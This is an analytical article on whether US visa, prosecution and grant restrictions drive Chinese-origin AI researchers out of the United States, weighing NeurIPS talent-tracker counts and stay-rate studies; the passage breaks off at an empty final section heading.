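# Chinese-born AI researchers in the United States and the cost of restrictions

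## The argument that restrictions drive talent away

Scientists born in China do a large share of the advanced artificial intelligence (AI) research in the United States. Many arrived as graduate students, earned doctorates and joined American laboratories. China is also the United States' chief rival in the field, and since 2018 the US government has tried to keep American research from helping Chinese companies and the Chinese military. It has refused visas to some students, prosecuted academics and proposed cutting off federal money for joint projects. Some people would go further and limit what American AI researchers publish, because anyone in China can read an open paper or download an open model.

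A common reply is that such restrictions do more harm than good, because they drive away the Chinese-born scientists on whom American AI depends. The reply is short, but it contains several claims that need quite different evidence. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Chinese-origin researchers do much of the best AI research in the United States.
2. Most of them stay if the government lets them.
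3. Restrictions and suspicion push some of them out and deter others from coming.
4. This loss outweighs whatever the restrictions protect.

The conclusion that the United States should not impose the restrictions depends on all four premises. If the first is false, the departures do little harm. If the second is false, the country would lose these people anyway. If the third is false, something other than the restrictions explains the loss. Even if the first three are true, a large enough gain in security could justify losing some scientists, so the argument also needs the fourth.

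### Who makes the argument

Damien Ma, head of research at Carnegie China, a center of the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argued in the *Washington Post* in November 2026 that restrictions drive talent away. Ma opens with the career of Kaiming He, according to a summary of the article on a Chinese news portal, 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026). Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, where he co-wrote the paper on deep residual networks that *Nature* ranks as the most cited of this century. He now has tenure at MIT and a second post at Google DeepMind.

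In the talent counts Ma relies on, a researcher's *origin* is the country of their first university degree, regardless of birthplace or passport. Kaiming He counts as Chinese-origin because his first degree is from a Chinese university. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who grew up in Sichuan, does not, because her first degree is from Princeton. As a stand-in for "Chinese-born", the measure misses people who were born in China but took their first degree elsewhere.

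American AI's apparent dependence on researchers from China varies considerably with the measure used. Ma's article, as summarized by 凤凰网, cites a leaked list on which half the initial staff of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. It also cites an analysis by *The Economist* in which 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 held at least one degree from a Chinese university. Either figure would support the first premise, but they suggest losses of very different sizes. Ma advises Washington to rescind the order from President Trump's first term that restricts the entry of Chinese graduate students, arguing that rapid American progress at the frontier of AI depends heavily on top researchers from China.

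The second premise is about staying in the United States, and two statistics with similar names bear on it. A *stay rate* is the share of foreign researchers already in the United States, usually new PhDs, who are still there after a stated number of years. If 100 Chinese students finish American doctorates in one year and 80 of them live in the United States five years later, the five-year stay rate is 80 percent. *Home retention* is the share of people with a first degree from a country who now work in that country. For Chinese-origin authors at NeurIPS, a leading annual AI conference, it was 69 percent in 2025. The two can move independently, because home retention rises when more young researchers never leave China, even if nobody who went to America comes back. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) combines the first two premises, arguing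 that American strength in AI has endured and that Chinese talent built it.

The third premise requires separating reasons to leave a country from reasons to go to another, which migration researchers call *push factors* and *pull factors*. Many Chinese researchers in the United States are wary of traveling abroad for fear that officials will not let them back in, according to press reporting that Low (2025) reposted. That fear is a push factor. Yang Zhilin's return to China is an example of a pull factor. When Yang finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, Apple was interested and postdoctoral places were open at Stanford and MIT. Yang's supervisor recalled that Yang went back to avoid a lifelong regret of never having tried to start a company, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). Yang's company, Moonshot AI, is now one of China's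 leading model developers.

A restriction may also have a *chilling effect*, changing the behavior of people who have not been investigated or barred but fear they could be. Much of the testimony for the third premise describes such an effect. A Chinese student planning a computer science PhD in America told Chen (2026), in *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*, that the new visa rules of July 2026 had created a dilemma. *Judge Rules Against Department of Homeland Security Four-Year Visa Cap* (Connolly and Rose, 2026) reports that Harvard's president, Alan Garber, warned the same month that shifting immigration policy could deter students from coming. Low's repost also mentions Yao Shunyu, a researcher who left the AI company Anthropic partly over its executives' public statements about China. But Yao went to Google, so the United States did not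 lose a researcher. Testimony of this kind makes the third premise believable but doesn't show how many people left or stayed away.

The fullest statement of the fourth premise is Simon's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (2026), a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors restraint in foreign policy. Simon describes a contest between two systems for producing and using talent, and sees openness as the American system's main advantage. Simon grants that limiting access may weaken China, which had 372,000 students in American higher education at the 2019 peak, but argues that the limits risk harming the United States more. John Villasenor similarly argues in Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) that reviving the inflow of foreign technologists is the single most important step for keeping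 American leadership.

A second Quincy Institute paper, *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, argues that because China is now a scientific leader, the United States loses sight of Chinese work when it cuts ties. The number of joint papers has already fallen by about 20 percent. This loss of knowledge may well be a good reason to oppose restrictions, but it should not count as evidence that they drive talent away, because it would remain even if every Chinese-born scientist in America stayed.

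### The case for restrictions

The US government has defended its restrictions on security grounds. The proclamation on Chinese graduate students, which President Trump signed on May 29, 2020, and which took effect that June, is based on the charge that Beijing uses some students and postdoctoral researchers to collect intellectual property, in part for its military. On May 29, 2026, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed to bar federal grant money from collaborations with China and certain other countries. The aim is to ensure that federal funds do not, directly or indirectly, support activities "that may pose a risk to U.S. national security" (OMB, 2026). As proof of the risk, OMB cites Congress's recognition of it for some agencies, but the passage describes no case in which a joint project leaked anything. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) defended the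 July 2026 student visa rule as a safeguard against fraud and security threats, according to The Dispute Index's *DHS duration of status rule vacated* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Seeks Revival Of Blocked Fixed-Term Visa Rule* reports that the administration also told the court the rule was critical for national security.

Advocates outside government worry more about people than about papers. Splice Today's *America's AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question*, an opinion piece, argues that the United States has spent four years debating chip exports while nobody needs anything like a security clearance to work on frontier AI. It adds that no Chinese laboratory would give an American engineer the same access. *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, disputes the second premise, arguing that many of China's leading researchers earned doctorates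 at Stanford, MIT or Carnegie Mellon and then took home "the tacit art of doing research".

The student newspaper's complaint is serious, but it is not obvious which policy it supports. If the harm comes from trained people going home, a rule that makes America harder to live in adds to that harm. The complaint better supports admitting fewer students, but that brings back the loss described in the first premise, because it also keeps out students who would have stayed.

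China might also draw people back whatever Washington did. Over the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered lucrative research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) reports that a growing number of AI researchers are going back. Yang seems to have returned in 2019 only because of China's appeal, and if most returns are like that, lifting every American restriction would keep few people in the United States.

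A July 2026 study from the Hoover Institution and Stanford, summarized by Hsiao (2026) in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, found that China now produces frontier-model researchers who never trained, worked or published abroad, while also drawing back others who spent years in American institutions. The study concludes that visa curbs and export controls alone can no longer close the gap. This is a difficulty for both sides of the debate, because entry restrictions cannot hold back researchers who never meant to come to the United States, and a more open immigration policy will not attract them.

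Nobody has weighed the two sides of the fourth premise against each other. AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal by a biologists' association that opposes the rule, notes that OMB concedes it could not quantify what its proposal would cost. Nor have the opponents quantified the security benefit they would give up. CSIS's *Research Collaboration in an Era of Strategic Competition*, from another Washington think tank, accepts both the risk and the dependence and calls for as much openness as the protection of sensitive work allows. That position is sensible, but it does not settle how the two sides compare.

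### Four kinds of restriction and their legal state

The term "restrictions" covers measures that affect people in different ways, and several of the most disputed were not in force in early December 2026.

**Entry.** The 2020 proclamation bars Chinese graduate students and researchers whom the government links to China's program for turning civilian technology to military use. It apparently still stands, since Ma called in November 2026 for it to be rescinded. Foreign students may normally remain for as long as they keep to the terms of their status. A DHS rule would have limited them to a fixed stay of at most four years, after which they would have had to apply for more time. Garber called this odd, since a typical PhD takes longer. Judge F. Dennis Saylor of the federal court in Boston blocked the rule the day before it was due to take effect in September. *Judge Strikes Down Trump's New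 Visa Limit on Foreign Students* (Rahman, 2026) reports that he vacated it on November 16 as "arbitrary and capricious" and beyond the powers Congress gave the department. Saylor found that DHS had not explained how the new system would catch more fraud, or why its benefits outweighed what Connolly and Rose quote as the "immense costs" of dropping the old one.

Work visas have become more expensive too. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on many new petitions for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. The charge was initially set to last twelve months. Whether it was renewed past September 2026 is unconfirmed, but in October The Straits Times still wrote that the administration had made foreign researchers harder to hire.

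In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, under which investigators pursued many academics. Prosecutors can still bring individual cases under ordinary fraud and trade-secret law.

Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, a clause in the yearly spending laws, has kept NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China. *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026), a memo by the law firm Debevoise, explains that OMB's proposal would extend that approach to all federal assistance and to several other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The ban would cover travel and overheads as well as research. An agency head could grant an exception for work that poses no security risk and serves the national interest, and researchers could still collaborate using non-federal money.

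Scientists objected in large numbers. The *Washington Post* analyzed 50,000 of the nearly half a million public comments and found about 88 percent of them negative, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A stopgap spending law, which passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, forbids OMB to finalize the rule before December 11, 2026, as Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports. The rule therefore remains a proposal, as McLean (2026) describes it in *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say*. OMB may finalize it after that date unless Congress extends the freeze.

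Agencies can act on their own in the meantime. In July the National Science Foundation, a main funder of university computer science, moved to ban its grantees from working with many Chinese institutions and their employees. AIBS notes that the foundation later removed from its draft grant terms the provisions based solely on OMB's proposal, but the July measure may not have been among them.

Of the measures above, only OMB's proposal would affect publishing. *New Trump administration rules on federal science funding* (Salem, 2026) describes it as restricting open-access publication and conferences. These restrictions would be conditions on federal grants, so they would not apply to a company that pays for its own research.

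### From entry and prosecution to publication

The reply to people who want less open AI research draws a conclusion about publication, but the main studies of whether Chinese-born scientists leave are about entry and prosecution. Ma's own recommendation is about entry. Those findings do not automatically apply to limits on publishing. A visa refusal or an indictment affects a particular person, often because of a tie to China, whereas a limit on publishing applies to everyone in the laboratory, whatever their nationality, and forces nobody to leave the country.

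A publication limit might still burden the same people more heavily in at least two ways, though both are inferences from how careers and export rules work, not measured effects.

One way restrictions could drive researchers away is by hurting their academic standing. Young researchers get posts by publishing, and those from abroad may also need papers to stay in the country, because American immigration law counts scholarly articles among the evidence for the visas and green cards reserved for people of extraordinary ability. A Chinese postdoctoral researcher who could not publish for two years might lose ground with both hiring committees and the immigration service, while an American colleague would lose ground only with hiring committees.

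Restrictions could also drive researchers away through export law. Under US export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The rule covers students and engineers on temporary visas but not permanent residents. The regulations also exempt fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to restrict for commercial or security reasons. A publication limit could take a project out of that exemption. The university might then need a license before a Chinese doctoral student could work on the controlled part of the project, and it would be easier to leave the student off. How often this would happen depends on how much AI technology the control lists cover, since the deemed-export rule would seldom require a license for uncontrolled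 material.

Researchers with Chinese degrees work at OpenAI even though it publishes little about how it builds its strongest models, which is some evidence against the argument that restrictions drive talent away. But they chose to accept that secrecy along with the salary, and they might react differently to a government order imposed on a university department.

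## Where top AI researchers come from and where they work

Most of the evidence for the first premise, that Chinese-origin researchers do much of the best AI research in the United States, comes from one series of counts, the Global AI Talent Tracker. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, published the first edition in 2020 and the second in 2023. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Carnegie China took over the series and published a third edition in September 2026. Damien Ma, who argues against restrictions, was MacroPolo's managing director and co-wrote the third edition. His involvement makes an outside check more valuable, though it is no reason to distrust the counts. *The Economist* ran such a check in 2026.

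### How the tracker counts

Each edition samples the authors whose papers NeurIPS accepted that year and records where each person earned a first degree, went to graduate school and works now. Someone with a first degree from Peking University and a Berkeley doctorate who now works for Google in California counts as Chinese-origin, American-trained and American-based. Doctoral students count as working at their universities. The edition then calculates each group's share of the sample and compares it with earlier years.

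MacroPolo calls these authors "top-tier", meaning roughly the top 20 percent of AI researchers. It bases that figure on the conference's acceptance rate, which its *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports as 21.6 percent in 2019 and 25.6 percent in 2022. The label is loose because the rate is a share of papers rather than researchers, and a person named on five submissions has five chances of getting in.

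The samples differ a good deal in size. The first edition followed 675 people, whom MacroPolo drew at random from the 2019 authors, according to *Mapping AI’s Talent Pipeline*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The third, Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Ma and Binyi Yang, covers about 40 percent of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025, or 10,280 people according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Ma and Yang could trace these people's full careers through OpenReview, the conference's submission website, where researchers enter their own histories. AI tools processed the entries and people checked the results, according to Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026).

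| Edition | Conference and sample | Chinese-origin share | Working in the US | Working in China | Home retention, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo, 2020 | NeurIPS 2019, 675 authors | 29% | 59% | 11% | 34% |
| MacroPolo, 2023 | NeurIPS 2022, random sample | 47% | 42% (Carnegie: 46%) | 27% (Carnegie) | 57% (Carnegie) |
| Carnegie Endowment, 2026 | NeurIPS 2025, 10,280 authors | 57% | 34% | 41% | 69% |

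The two figures for the United States in 2022 describe the same conference, and the reason they differ is unconfirmed. They may use different rules for assigning researchers to countries. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) sorted American institutions by the location of their headquarters, but Chinese-origin researchers by where they physically were. Under the headquarters rule, a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory counts toward the American share, so switching to that rule would raise the American figure. Leaving out authors with incomplete histories could also have changed it. Between 2022 and 2025, the American share fell by 12 percentage points using Carnegie's 2022 figure and by 8 using MacroPolo's, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction.

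### The Economist's check

The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. It found that 68 percent of authors with a first degree from China worked in China, nearly the same as Carnegie's figure. It also found that about 37 percent of all authors worked for Chinese organizations and 32 percent for American ones.

The two counts differ on origin. Half the authors in the magazine's sample had a first degree from China, against 57 percent in Carnegie's. Chance alone probably does not explain the 7-point gap. The magazine's sample covers 4,000 authors on 600 papers, and co-authors tend to come from the same place, but even if each paper counted as a single observation, the margin of error would be only about 4 points either way. The more likely cause is that Carnegie could use only people with complete OpenReview profiles.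 If Chinese students complete their profiles more often than engineers at American companies do, Carnegie's sample will overrepresent people from China.

The institutional rankings give some support to this suspicion. Carnegie's top three are Peking University, Tsinghua University and South Korea's KAIST, whereas Google was first in 2022. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites another count of NeurIPS 2025 authors, by the data project AI World, which still ranks Google second, behind Tsinghua.

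### How much the United States depends on them

In the 2019 sample, about 29 percent of researchers in the United States were of Chinese origin. This share is the one relevant to the first premise, rather than the Chinese-origin share of the whole pool. KrASIA cites a Paulson Institute figure of 38 percent, apparently from the second edition. In that edition, people of American and Chinese origin together made up 75 percent of the top tier at American institutions, up from 58 percent.

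The evidence since then is mixed. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the Chinese-origin share among US-based researchers rose by 4 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. The Economist puts the share at about 35 percent in 2025, which would be a slight fall from 38 percent, but its subsample of US-based authors is small enough that the fall could be noise. It finds that an equal share took their first degree in the United States. By either estimate, more than a third of the NeurIPS authors working in the United States took their first degree in China.

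In 2020, MacroPolo estimated what would happen if the United States canceled the visas and immigration status of every Chinese-origin AI researcher in the country and all of them went back to China. The United States would lose 29 percent of its top-tier researchers, China's number would more than double, and the American lead would shrink by about two-thirds.

Of the 675 researchers in the sample, about 398 worked in the United States and 72 in China, a lead of 326. Moving 29 percent of the US group, or 115 people, to China would leave 283 in the United States and 187 in China. The lead would fall to 96, a drop of about 70 percent, which is close to MacroPolo's two-thirds given the rounding. The effect is so large because each move lowers the US total by one and raises China's by one.

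The double counting depends on MacroPolo's stated assumption that everyone returns to China. Expelled researchers might well prefer Canada, Britain or Singapore. If half of the 115 went to such places, the US lead would shrink by a little over half, and if none went to China it would shrink by 35 percent. The United States would lose 115 people in every case. The exercise also leaves the vacated posts empty, though employers would fill some of them, perhaps with less good researchers.

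In another MacroPolo scenario, closer to what governments have considered, only Chinese students would lose their visas. The number of top-tier AI students in the United States would fall by 32 percent, and the number in China would more than triple. MacroPolo does not give the effect on the whole American pool of top-tier researchers, but it can be estimated from its other figures. It calculates that removing all foreign students would cut student numbers by more than 60 percent and the pool by nearly 20 percent, so students must be a little under a third of the pool. Losing 32 percent of them would shrink the pool by roughly a tenth at once, and by more later, since most of the foreigners in it first came for graduate school.

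If we repeat the full removal with *The Economist*'s figures for 2025, the United States would lose 35 percent of its researchers, somewhat more than in 2019. Those researchers would increase China's total by only about 30 percent, compared with 160 percent in 2019.

Nobody proposes to expel every Chinese-origin scientist, so the scenario is most useful for estimating the effect of smaller losses. For every 10 percent of these researchers who leave, the United States loses about 3 percent of its NeurIPS authors. The third premise concerns how many would leave, and the tracker has no data on that.

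### Why more of them now work in China

Nearly everyone in the sample who works in China also took a first degree there. The share of the pool working in China is therefore close to the product of two other figures:

share working in China ≈ Chinese-origin share × home retention

This gives 46 × 0.57, or about 26 percent, in 2022 and 57 × 0.69, or about 39 percent, in 2025. (The 46 is Carnegie's figure for 2022, a point below MacroPolo's.) The measured shares were 27.1 and 40.6 percent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The difference of about one point is people in China with foreign first degrees, some of whom were presumably born there.

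About half of the 13-point rise in China's share came from producing more of the world's top researchers, and about half from more of them staying. If China had produced more researchers but kept the same proportion of them, its share would have risen by about 6 points. If it had kept a larger proportion but produced no more, the rise would have been between 5 and 6 points. The remainder comes from the two changes acting together.

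This even split depends on Carnegie's high figure for Chinese origin. If we instead compare *The Economist*'s figures for 2025 (50 percent Chinese origin and 68 percent retention) with those for 2022 (47 and 58 percent), the rise is only about 7 points, and about 70 percent of it comes from retention.

American restrictions have little to do with the growth in the share of top AI researchers who come from China. China has added more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programs since 2018, over 300 of them at its most elite universities, Ma told the *New York Times* in a report carried by WRAL TechWire as *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*. These programs can explain only part of the growth, because a student who entered one in 2018 would have graduated in 2022, and the Chinese-origin share had already risen from 29 to 47 percent by the conference at the end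 of that year. Ma also noted that many of the programs teach industrial applications rather than the technology behind chatbots.

Restrictions could matter in the second half. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that more researchers are likely staying in China because jobs are easier to find in its growing AI industry and because tighter visa rules make it harder to go to the United States. In either case, the data would show a person with a Chinese degree working in China. The tracker records where people are but not why, so it cannot be used to determine how much of the rise is due to each reason.

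Ma and Yang cite the May 2020 proclamation as their example of a visa restriction. It was in force well before the 2022 conference, so its introduction alone cannot explain a change after that date. Its effect might have been delayed, though, because many of the doctoral students who published in 2022 had chosen their graduate schools before the proclamation, and most of those who published in 2025 chose afterward.

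Figures for other countries give a rough idea of how much of the trend toward staying home is particular to China. MacroPolo found that almost all top-tier researchers with Indian first degrees had gone abroad in 2019, but by 2022 a fifth of them worked in India, which the restrictions on China did not target. Over the same three years, which included the pandemic, the share of all top-tier researchers working outside the country of their first degree fell from 55 to 42 percent. Chinese researchers account for much of this fall. Their share abroad dropped from 66 to 43 percent, while the share among everyone else dropped from about half to about two-fifths. So some general cause was keeping researchers at home, and there was an additional cause in China, which could be the AI boom, American policy or both.

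The Economist also reports that 12 percent of Chinese-origin authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned to China by 2019, and 28 percent by 2025. Three-fifths of all Chinese-origin authors in the 2025 group had stayed in China for graduate school. If at most two-fifths studied abroad and 28 percent of those returned, returnees account for no more than about 11 percentage points of the 68 percent now in China. The share in China rose by 34 points between 2019 and 2025, so at least two-thirds of the rise came from people who did their graduate work there. If restrictions contributed, they probably did so mainly by keeping students from coming to the United States, since too few established scientists left to account for most of the change.

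*The Economist* reported evidence that some Chinese researchers choose to work in China and that others are shut out of America. Young researchers who had recently moved back from America, or moved between the countries, said that China's strong job market, interesting work and closeness to family outweighed the long hours and fierce competition. The Chinese government's Qiming Plan recruits scientists with salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), grants and help with housing. Ma told reporters that pay at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI is now "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's. Purdue University, however, withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked it to document its researchers' ties to institutions in China. If those students went on to publish from a Chinese university, they would raise home retention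 even though they had not chosen to stay away from America.

### A smaller share of a larger field

NeurIPS has grown so fast that the number of its authors in the United States rose while their share fell, so the falling share does not indicate an exodus. The trackers count 2,671 accepted papers in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025. The 2022 papers had about 9,900 authors, according to Paper Digest's *NeurIPS 2022 Highlights* (2022). If Carnegie's shares hold for all authors, the number working in the United States rose from about 4,600 to 8,800, and the number in China from about 2,700 to 10,400.

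These numbers are rough. The number of authors grew faster than the number of papers, so longer author lists may explain part of the increase. Sources also count the papers differently. NeurIPS (2022) gives its own total for 2022 as 2,905, and KrASIA reports 5,290 for 2025. But even if we use the higher figure for 2022 and the lower one for 2025, and assume that the number of authors grew no faster than the number of papers, the American total still rose by about a third.

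NeurIPS may also have become less exclusive as it has grown. It received 9,634 submissions in 2022 and 21,575 in 2025, and it still accepts about a quarter of them, so its authors are now a much larger group. If the number of outstanding researchers has grown more slowly than the conference, the American count overstates how many the country has gained.

The number of Chinese-origin researchers has grown so much that the United States can rely on them as much as ever while attracting a much smaller proportion of them. In 2019, 56 percent of the Chinese-origin researchers in the sample were in the United States. In *The Economist*'s 2025 data, American organizations employed 32 percent of all authors, and 35 percent of those were of Chinese origin. This group made up about 11 percent of all authors and a little over a fifth of Chinese-origin authors.

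The Straits Times reported that in 2025 there were 30 AI researchers of Chinese origin in the United States for every one of American origin in China. The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022. It counts researchers regardless of when they moved, so it does not measure one year's migration. It also partly reflects the size of the two groups, because Carnegie counts more than four times as many Chinese-origin researchers as American-origin ones. After adjusting for that difference, a Chinese-origin researcher is about seven times as likely to be in the United States as an American-origin researcher is to be in China. Some of the researchers in China counted as American may be Chinese citizens who took a first degree in the United States and went home.

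Carnegie reports a net brain gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. In its sample of 10,280 researchers, about 3,500 worked in the United States and about 1,340 had American first degrees, a difference close to the reported gain. The gain therefore reflects all past moves by people in the sample, and it would stay positive for years even if nobody new arrived.

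### What the conference leaves out

All three editions and *The Economist*'s check depend on one conference, NeurIPS, so their agreement is not evidence that it is representative. MacroPolo (2019), a forerunner of the tracker, said that citation counts, other conferences and machine learning contests should supplement the NeurIPS data. One broader measure points the same way. *The Economist* reports that the data firm Digital Science finds more active AI researchers in China than in America, Britain and Europe combined. That count includes many people who would never publish at NeurIPS, and 47 percent of China's total are students, compared with about 30 percent in the West.

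*The Economist* gives two reasons to think that papers at the conference overstate China's strength. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion. Chinese companies also tend to release their models openly and may encourage staff to publish, while much of America's best talent works in laboratories that keep their methods secret. Both would make the American share of top researchers look smaller than it is. The second edition partly corrects for this by also looking at a more select group, roughly the top 2 percent, and found that far more of them worked in the United States than in any other country.

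The tracker also probably undercounts Chinese-born researchers in the United States, because it classifies people by where they earned their first degree. Suspicion of Chinese scientists would presumably affect the people it misses as much as it affects graduates of Tsinghua.

The first premise is harder to test at the companies that build the strongest American models, because they publish the least. Of the 483 GPT-5 contributors whom *The Economist* examined, 15 percent had a Chinese degree, less than half the proportion among American-based NeurIPS authors. But the list includes marketing, design and leadership staff, so the share among researchers alone could be much higher. The leaked list from Meta covers a single laboratory at its founding. Published research supports the premise well, but the evidence from frontier companies is limited to a few staff lists.

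## Whether Chinese-born researchers stay in the United States

Counts of conference authors show where researchers are in a given year, but not how long they stay. Testing the second premise, that most Chinese-origin researchers stay if the government lets them, requires studies that follow the same people over time. Only a few exist, and the main one on AI graduates predates the 2020 proclamation on Chinese graduate students.

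### Graduates up to 2019

*Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, published in December 2019 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on the career histories of 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates of American universities and 43,000 immigration records of AI professionals. About 90 percent of the international graduates took a job in the United States, and more than 80 percent stayed for at least five years. Chinese graduates stayed more often than most. Their five-year stay rate was 91 percent, according to a *Foreign Policy* passage that CSET reproduces. Graduates from India, Iran and Taiwan also stayed at rates above 90 percent, compared with about 75 percent for Europeans.

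The five-year figures are probably based on far fewer than 2,000 careers. Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) say in *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* that the career data cover people who graduated from top-ranked programs between 2014 and 2018. Most of them had graduated less than five years before the study appeared, so CSET must have relied on the earliest graduates or on its other sources.

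Fewer than 20 percent of the graduates who left went to China. Most went to American allies and partners such as Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea. CSET's figure covers leavers of every nationality, so it does not show that Chinese graduates who leave rarely go home. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 international graduates are Chinese, that 9 percent of those 400 leave, and that 190 of the 1,000 leave in total. The 36 Chinese leavers would be about 19 percent of all leavers, so every one of them could have gone to China and the share would still be under 20 percent.

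CSET found no decline in retention in recent years. Zwetsloot, the study's lead author, wrote elsewhere that almost all the available evidence contradicted the general belief that the United States was keeping less of its top international talent. An earlier Carnegie Endowment report on Trump-era policies toward Chinese scientists cites less reassuring National Science Foundation data for all of science and engineering. Of Chinese PhDs from 2006 to 2008, 90 percent were still in the country after ten years, but only 83 percent of those from 2011 to 2013 were there after five. A larger share of the later graduates had left in half the time. The restrictions that began in 2018 can explain little of the difference, because both measurements date from about 2016 to 2018.

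In the study, CSET warned that the United States would lose "a vital asset" unless it reformed immigration, because the obstacles were growing while other countries recruited harder. It cited legal challenges to Optional Practical Training, the program that lets foreign graduates work for up to three years, and an estimate that an Indian AI PhD would wait around 50 years for a green card. These were good reasons to worry, but CSET had not observed the departures it predicted. Using the study as evidence that restrictions drive researchers away means relying on that forecast, since its data showed people staying.

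### Why some graduates leave

CSET also surveyed graduates about their reasons between November 2019 and January 2020. Aiken and her co-authors wrote to 2,325 people with American AI doctorates and received 254 complete responses, a response rate of 11 percent. Only 43 respondents worked outside the United States. When these 43 were asked to explain in their own words why they had left, half gave family reasons, 35 percent mentioned research opportunities elsewhere, and 23 percent, or about ten people, mentioned immigration problems. A larger share, 33 percent, called the US immigration system extremely relevant when the survey listed it as a possible reason, compared with 60 percent for jobs abroad and 57 percent for family.

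Many people who stayed were also unhappy with the immigration system. Of the 69 non-citizens working in the United States who answered the question, 60 percent reported significant difficulties with it, and more than three-quarters of those said the difficulties made them more likely to leave. They were still in the country, though, and their answers are better evidence of frustration than of how many will leave.

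The survey is weak on Chinese graduates in particular because only 21 respondents were born in China. Fifteen of them saw some likelihood of returning at some point in their careers, which is weak evidence that they will return. The survey also missed many who had already gone back. According to Aiken and colleagues, 17 percent of the graduates whose email addresses CSET could not find worked in China, compared with 1 percent of those whose addresses it found. If Chinese graduates were leaving because they felt unwelcome, the survey would probably not have detected it.

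### The same 100 researchers six years later

The first edition of MacroPolo's talent tracker, in 2020, gave a stay rate close to CSET's. Among Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors who had finished graduate school in the United States, 88 percent had stayed to work there and 10 percent had gone back to China. The sample mixed recent graduates with mid-career and veteran researchers, so the 88 percent does not measure how many stayed for a fixed number of years after graduating.

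In 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in that sample who had been at American institutions in 2019. They found that 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones, and 3 were elsewhere. Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and 6 were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research.

A sample of 100 leaves considerable uncertainty. If these people were a random draw from all comparable researchers, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 79 to 92 percent for the share who stayed and from about 6 to 17 percent for the share who moved to China. The follow-up's loss of 13 percent over six years is about 2.3 percent a year, compared with about 1.9 percent a year in CSET's data, where 91 percent stayed over five years. But the follow-up's interval runs from 1.4 to 3.9 percent a year, so the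 departure rate may be unchanged or may have doubled.

The 87 percent may also overstate how likely Chinese-born researchers are to stay in the United States. Many of these researchers already had careers there in 2019, and settled people move less than new graduates do. The pandemic also made it harder to return to China, which restricted arrivals from March 2020 and did not fully reopen until 2023. MacroPolo's 88 percent describes people who had stayed up to 2019, when the follow-up begins, so the two figures cover successive periods. If 88 percent of a group stays at first and 87 percent of those are still there six years later, 77 percent of the original group remains.

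Newer graduates may be leaving at a higher rate. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that 70 percent of the AI researchers around them stay and 30 percent return to China. That is one person's impression, but Chinese companies are competing for these researchers. Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou all had recruiting booths at NeurIPS. *The Economist*'s finding that a growing share of Chinese-origin authors with foreign graduate degrees work in China also suggests that more are leaving, although it covers degrees from every foreign country.

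The longest record, from *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), covers all nationalities. The researchers linked roughly 800,000 science and engineering PhDs awarded by US universities from 1980 to 2019 to the graduates' later publications, and inferred each person's location from the institutions named on the papers. About 10 percent had left the United States after five years, 20 percent after ten and 25 percent after fifteen. In AI, between 20 and 30 percent left within fifteen years. Because these rates include Americans, they understate departures among foreign graduates. The overall fifteen-year rate is about half the foreign share of graduates, so if nearly all the leavers were foreign, about half of the foreign graduates in the data left within fifteen years.

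That would be a much lower stay rate than the National Science Foundation's 90 percent after ten years. Part of the gap may come from the foundation's surveys, which sample fewer people abroad and get fewer replies from them. The publication data probably understate the stay rate, because they cover only graduates with at least five papers. They leave out people who join American companies and stop publishing, but include those who become professors in Beijing. The five-year figures for Chinese AI graduates are fairly reliable, but nobody has a good estimate of how many are still in the United States after fifteen years.

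### Whether a few returnees matter more than the average

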